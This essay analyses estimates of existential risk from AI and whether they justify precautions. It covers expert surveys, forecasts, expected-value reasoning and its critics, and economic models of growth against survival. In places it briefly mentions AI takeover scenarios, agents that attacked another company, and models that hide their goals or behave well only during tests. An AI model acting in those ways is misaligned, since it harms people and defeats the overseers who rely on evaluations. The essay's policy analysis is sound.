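*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording from the 2023 round as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than extinction and would presumably include a future where everyone survives but AI permanently controls every government and army. The question also has no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the next 20 years or the next 500.

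Answers varied widely, and the commentator Hanania reports that the middle half ran from 1% to 25%. Between 2023 and 2024, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion could have moved the median from one popular answer to the next.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames its question. Asking people to put a number on extinction may itself make extinction seem more likely. But respondents can give low answers, and at least a quarter in the latest round said 1% or less. AI Impacts also got similar answers from four versions of the question. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results can be consistent,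 because someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance may worry more about a problem that seems almost certain.

The 10% should already reflect doubt about AGI, because AI Impacts asked about future AI advances in general, and a respondent who doubts AGI should have given a lower answer. Multiplying it by 0.8 for AGI and 0.5 for ASI would count the same doubts twice and wrongly reduce it to 4%. To find the chance of catastrophe if ASI arrives, one would divide the risk from ASI by the chance of ASI. If the whole 10% came from ASI, and ASI had a 40% chance of arriving, the result would be 25%. It would be lower if some of the 10% came from other kinds of AI.

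In the 2016 survey, by contrast, respondents judged what effect HLMI would have if it existed. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so it is valid to multiply that figure by the chance of HLMI.

### What forecasters estimate

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did so for two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The table gives the median expert's answers:

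| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's 10% for rapid progress measures something different from the AI Impacts median, although the numbers look similar. The institute's definition would cover an event that killed more than 800 million people even if humanity recovered, but not a peaceful, permanent AI takeover. Its 10% also assumes rapid progress, so here it would be right to multiply by the chance of that scenario and then add the risk from the other scenarios.

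AI could still be an assistant in 2030 and become AGI in 2045, so the slow column doesn't show the risk in a world without AGI. The clearest estimate for that world is the 0.08% for the period up to 2030. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would add up to about 1.3% by 2100. This is a very rough calculation, since AI could become much more dangerous without reaching AGI, or defences against it could improve.

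Smaller groups can give very different answers depending on how organisers choose them. In 2023, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together people who already disagreed strongly. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If the groups disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive, the sceptics would have to put the chance of AGI at 0.6% or less. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters as a group now tend to think AGI is likely this century. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from different expectations about what AGI would do.

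In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article that reported this, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), instead says "this decade", which is a much shorter period. Even with the longer period, Hubinger's claim is far stronger than the median answer to the AI Impacts survey, because it covers only extinction and only ten years.

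### Risks that need neither AGI nor ASI

An AI could help terrorists design a virus or attack a power grid and still be useless at most other work. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe several routes to catastrophe besides an AI that pursues goals of its own. People could misuse a system that works exactly as intended. A careless organisation could give an unreliable system control of something essential, or competition could push companies and armies to use AI before it is safe. They also say people could lose control of fairly limited systems if enough institutions depended on them.

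Another route is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. It requires no sudden disaster. But people would hand over most important decisions only if AI were good enough at a wide range of work, so doubt about AGI probably reduces this risk more than it reduces the risk of an engineered virus.

Doubt about AGI also matters less for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

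Forecasts of cybercrime show the same pattern. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Expected losses are about a third lower with slow progress than with rapid progress, while the experts' estimated risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 is four-fifths lower.

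Most of these harms would not be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an extinction scenario must explain why nobody stops the disaster and why people in remote places fail to survive and rebuild. A cyberattack that shut down a continent's electricity would not normally meet that standard. An engineered pandemic is a more plausible candidate. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to prevent any future revolt could also permanently destroy humanity's prospects, without killing most people.

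Researchers are more worried about some of these dangers than about AI with the wrong goals. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 69% to 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The share was 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### What a later date changes

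Believing that AGI will come later is different from believing that it will never come. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving eventually, and the other inputs are 50% and 10%, as in the first example. The eventual risk is 4% whether AGI would arrive in 2035 or 2085. With the 2085 date, an estimate that only counts risk before 2070 would be zero, even though the eventual risk is still 4%.

A later date can reduce the eventual risk if people use the extra time for effective safety work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this work lowers the chance of catastrophe given ASI by 3% of the previous year's value each year from 2026. If AGI and ASI arrived in 2035, the eventual risk would be about 3%. If they arrived in 2085, it would be about 0.7%. Without the safety work, it would be 4% in both cases.

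In the latest survey, researchers' forecasts put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 16 years away and full automation 72 years away. Sixteen years might be enough to train a new generation of safety researchers and pass some laws, but it could be too short to negotiate and enforce a treaty that every major power accepts.

The risk depends on how fast AI improves as well as when AGI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raised the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. Carlsmith expects gradual progress to produce accidents that people can learn from. They might respond by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. If AI improved very quickly, a small accident might give little warning before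 a much larger one.

Superintelligence that arrives late could leave less time for useful safety research than superintelligence that arrives early. If today's methods stall and a breakthrough in 2060 takes AI to superintelligence within a year, researchers would have had decades to study older systems, but only a year to test whether their safety methods worked on the new kind. If today's methods instead led gradually to superintelligence by 2045, researchers could spend nearly twenty years testing their safety methods on systems increasingly similar to it.

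## Should uncertain estimates of AGI and its dangers guide what we do now?

Rough estimates of the risk are enough to justify cheap precautions, but they are weak grounds for very expensive ones. The usual argument for acting on them relies on expected value. Critics object to the probabilities used, the value assigned to survival, and the argument's effect on public debate.

### The argument from expected value

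The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. A 50% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of 500 lives. A 1% chance of human extinction has an expected loss of about 80 million lives, even counting only people alive today. A less likely danger can therefore matter more than a likelier one if the loss would be much larger.

For a decision, the important number is how far a precaution lowers the risk. On this reasoning, a precaution is worth taking if

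fall in probability × size of loss > cost

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones puts a money value on reducing the danger. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person (about $85,000).

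Jones cautiously assumes that people face a 1% risk over the next decade, that they can't do anything about half of it, and that spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the rest. Even so, the best choice in his model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1% of America's output, or more than $310 billion a year.

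These results depend heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. With the same settings in Jones's equation, the best choice is to spend nothing if the decade's risk is below about 0.24%. But the first few million dollars of safety research might achieve far more per dollar than the model assumes, so a lower risk could still justify a small budget.

### Is it too early to prepare?

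The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. In TIME's retelling, humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is "out of office" and will respond when it returns. Russell thinks people are treating the arrival of superhuman AI in much the same way.

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a distant date is no reason to wait, because the time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to work on it. According to *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of his book, he would start even eighty years in advance.

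The comparison is imperfect because the aliens have said they are coming and the asteroid's path is known, whereas AGI might never arrive. That doubt reduces the expected benefit of preparing, but it doesn't justify waiting for certainty if preparation takes decades. A better reason to delay some of the work is that researchers can't test a safety method on a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Other work can start early, such as training researchers and finding out which methods work on present systems.

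Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, has compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

### Probabilities without a track record

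In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known objection to using these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of civilisations that built superintelligence. Another way is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. AI risk depends on future inventions and on politics, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

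The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's record, but records show very little about skill at predicting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet showing that she was worse would take around 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

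In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Their political argument is that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, anyone who wants to ban the open release of AI models should justify the ban to the people who would lose from it, and a guess isn't enough.

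In their more recent writing, Narayanan and Kapoor take the dangers seriously but still resist emergency measures. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The two also published a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance" according to their *At a glance*.

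A reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty makes leaving AI alone a gamble too. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a judgement about something that has never happened. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects the idea that governments can set "speculative" risks apart and not prepare for them.

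Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That seems right for bans, but it has little bearing on funding research or asking companies to report accidents. Their objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero, and they don't claim that it is.

Even highly skilled forecasters can also produce misleading forecasts. Another reader of the essay points out that astronomers might give an asteroid almost no chance of hitting Earth because they expect people to deflect it. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. Some low estimates of AI risk may similarly assume that governments will act, so a policymaker needs to know the risk with and without the policy she is considering.

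### Pascal's mugging

Critics who make the charge of "Pascal's mugging" accept the probabilities but object to multiplying them by enormous stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, and Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a short dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to come back tomorrow and use magic to give him an immense reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal admits any chance that the promise is true, even one in a quadrillion, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

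Most people conclude that something has gone wrong, though philosophers disagree about what. One suggestion is to ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold. Another is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. A third is to believe the mugger less the more he promises.

A probability of several per cent is far higher than the one in the mugger example. People routinely insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Jones's calculation also doesn't need fantastic stakes, because it counts only people who are already alive and values their lives as road-safety officials do.

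The charge has more force in two other cases. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. If the stakes were unlimited, existential risk would outrank every other problem whether its probability was 5% or one in a trillion, so the probability would no longer matter.

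The other case concerns small contributions, such as a research project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The project would save eight lives in expectation but, as with the mugging, would almost certainly make no difference. Handing over more wallets wouldn't make the mugger's story any more likely, but many such projects could together lower the risk by a meaningful amount, just as many votes can decide an election.

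Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that "several per cent" is a guess and that the true risk could be far smaller. The dispute would then be about the evidence again, and the comparison to Pascal's mugging wouldn't help resolve it.

### How much is it worth to survive this century?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that common calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. They are often based on the assumption that humanity will have a vast future if it avoids one catastrophe. But if the danger is high now and stays high, another catastrophe will probably end that future soon anyway.

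A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Let r be the risk of extinction this century and q the risk in each later one. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1/q centuries in total, counting this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is therefore worth

f × r ÷ q

centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, r and q cancel, and the answer is simply f. Removing all of this century's risk would then be worth just one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

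The table shows the value of halving a 20% risk this century:

| Risk in each later century | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | Half a century |
| 1% | 10 centuries |
| 0.1% | 100 centuries |

People who think the present danger is unusually high therefore can't assign an enormous value to reducing it unless they also believe that later centuries will be much safer. Some do believe this, and Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend enough on protection. A well-controlled superintelligence might end that period by helping to prevent other disasters. It might equally create new dangers, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question in advance.

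Thorstad's argument is a serious objection to claims that existential risk matters billions of times more than anything else. It is a much weaker objection to the case for reducing that risk at all, because half a century of life for everyone is worth a great deal and Jones's calculation doesn't count future generations.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics also complain that discussing extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". El Louadi claims that talk of extinction diverts money to problems nobody can yet work on and lets the biggest companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe.

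In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

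The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. The third and largest experiment found no such fall. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

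This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, where more for one cause can mean less for another. El Louadi's claims about funding and company influence therefore remain untested.

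Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Growth against survival

Slowing AI could also deprive people of large benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how big a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

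Under one common assumption, log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $40,000 a year to $80,000 adds as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. Under another, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Economists represent these assumptions with a number called γ, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

In Jones's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but first carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He assumes that an average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, total expected wellbeing comes to 325 units without the AI and 341.7 with it, if everyone survives. The largest risk worth taking is

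1 − (325 ÷ 341.7) ≈ 4.9%

With γ close to 1, it is 35%. The table gives the cut-off for other benefits too:

| What AI brings if everyone survives | Cut-off risk, γ close to 1 | Cut-off risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a slightly bigger gamble, because wellbeing levels off at 350 units however much people consume. Longer lives justify a much bigger one, because they don't lose their value as people get richer and, as Jones points out, they are measured in the same units as the risk of death.

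Someone who took the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey as the risk would go ahead with AI under the assumptions in the first column, but under those in the second only if she expected AI to halve death rates. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about whether to build it. Jones finds the 93% result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

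Putting more weight on the future can make the model's cut-off stricter or looser. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from about 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out some important considerations. People could wait until safety research had lowered the risk, which would postpone the benefits instead of giving them up. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover.

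### Cheap measures and a long halt

Some decisions need a more accurate estimate of the risk than others. A doctoral researcher who models AI risk makes this point in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter and suggests first working out what level of risk would change each decision.

Suppose, for example, that better evaluation of AI systems, together with a duty on companies to report serious incidents and near misses, costs 0.01% of national income a year. Suppose also that a ten-year halt to the development of more capable AI costs 10% a year. These figures are invented, but a large difference in cost is realistic. Over ten years, the costs come to $85 and $85,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, evaluation and reporting are worth their cost if they lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 118,000. The halt would have to lower it by 0.85 percentage points.

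| Risk without the measure | Share that evaluation and reporting must remove | Share that the halt must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | More than all of it |

A reader of Hanania's newsletter argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Evaluation would be worth having at either level, but the case for the halt depends more on the estimate. To be worthwhile, the halt would have to remove 43% of the risk if the chance of extinction is 2%, but only 5% of it if the chance is 17%.

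The case for evaluation and incident reporting depends little on beliefs about AGI. It requires only that AI systems sometimes do serious damage and that tests or reports would help prevent some of it. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, so these measures could be useful even if AI never becomes much more capable. They could still fail if, for example, companies hid incidents or a model behaved well only during tests.

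People who disagree about much else can support measures of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible. They make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy, along with resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that the two camps largely agree on policy priorities for the period before any strong AGI.

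A long halt asks for much more. Its supporter has to believe that:

- the risk is at least around 1%, and higher if the halt would remove only part of it;
- rival companies and countries would comply;
- people would use the time to make AI safer, so that the danger wouldn't simply return when the halt ended;
- the medicines and other benefits that people would have to wait for are worth less than the added safety.

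The halt would delay useful AI whether or not AGI is coming, but it could prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence only if AGI is coming. In that case, the halt could also cost much more. Growth at 10% a year instead of 2% would give each person about six extra years' worth of present income over a decade, so a halt that prevented that growth would far exceed the cost assumed in the table.

Perhaps the hardest question is whether rivals would comply. The pauses of 2026 were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how a decade-long halt would go. The Next Web reports that Russell, who takes the danger very seriously, doubted in his 2019 book that a ban on AI research could be "enforceable or effective". Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which would lose a great deal from a halt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises earlier campaigners for demanding extreme measures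 without enough evidence, although he also thinks real danger is considerably closer than it was in 2023.

Some proposals try to restrict AI without losing most of its benefits. *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026) describes AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 but the economy still grows explosively with the AI they allow. The reviewer finds the economics absurd because output grows by an average of 100% a year for part of the 2030s. Even with far slower growth, limiting only the most capable systems would sacrifice fewer benefits than halting all progress, but it would require reliable ways to tell which systems are over the limit.

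Better evaluation could provide these and also improve the decision about a halt. The case for a halt would become much stronger if tests showed that AI agents often hid their goals and that each generation did so more skilfully, and weaker if safety methods kept working as models became more capable. Governments could say in advance which results would lead them to act, so they wouldn't have to agree on a probability of extinction first.
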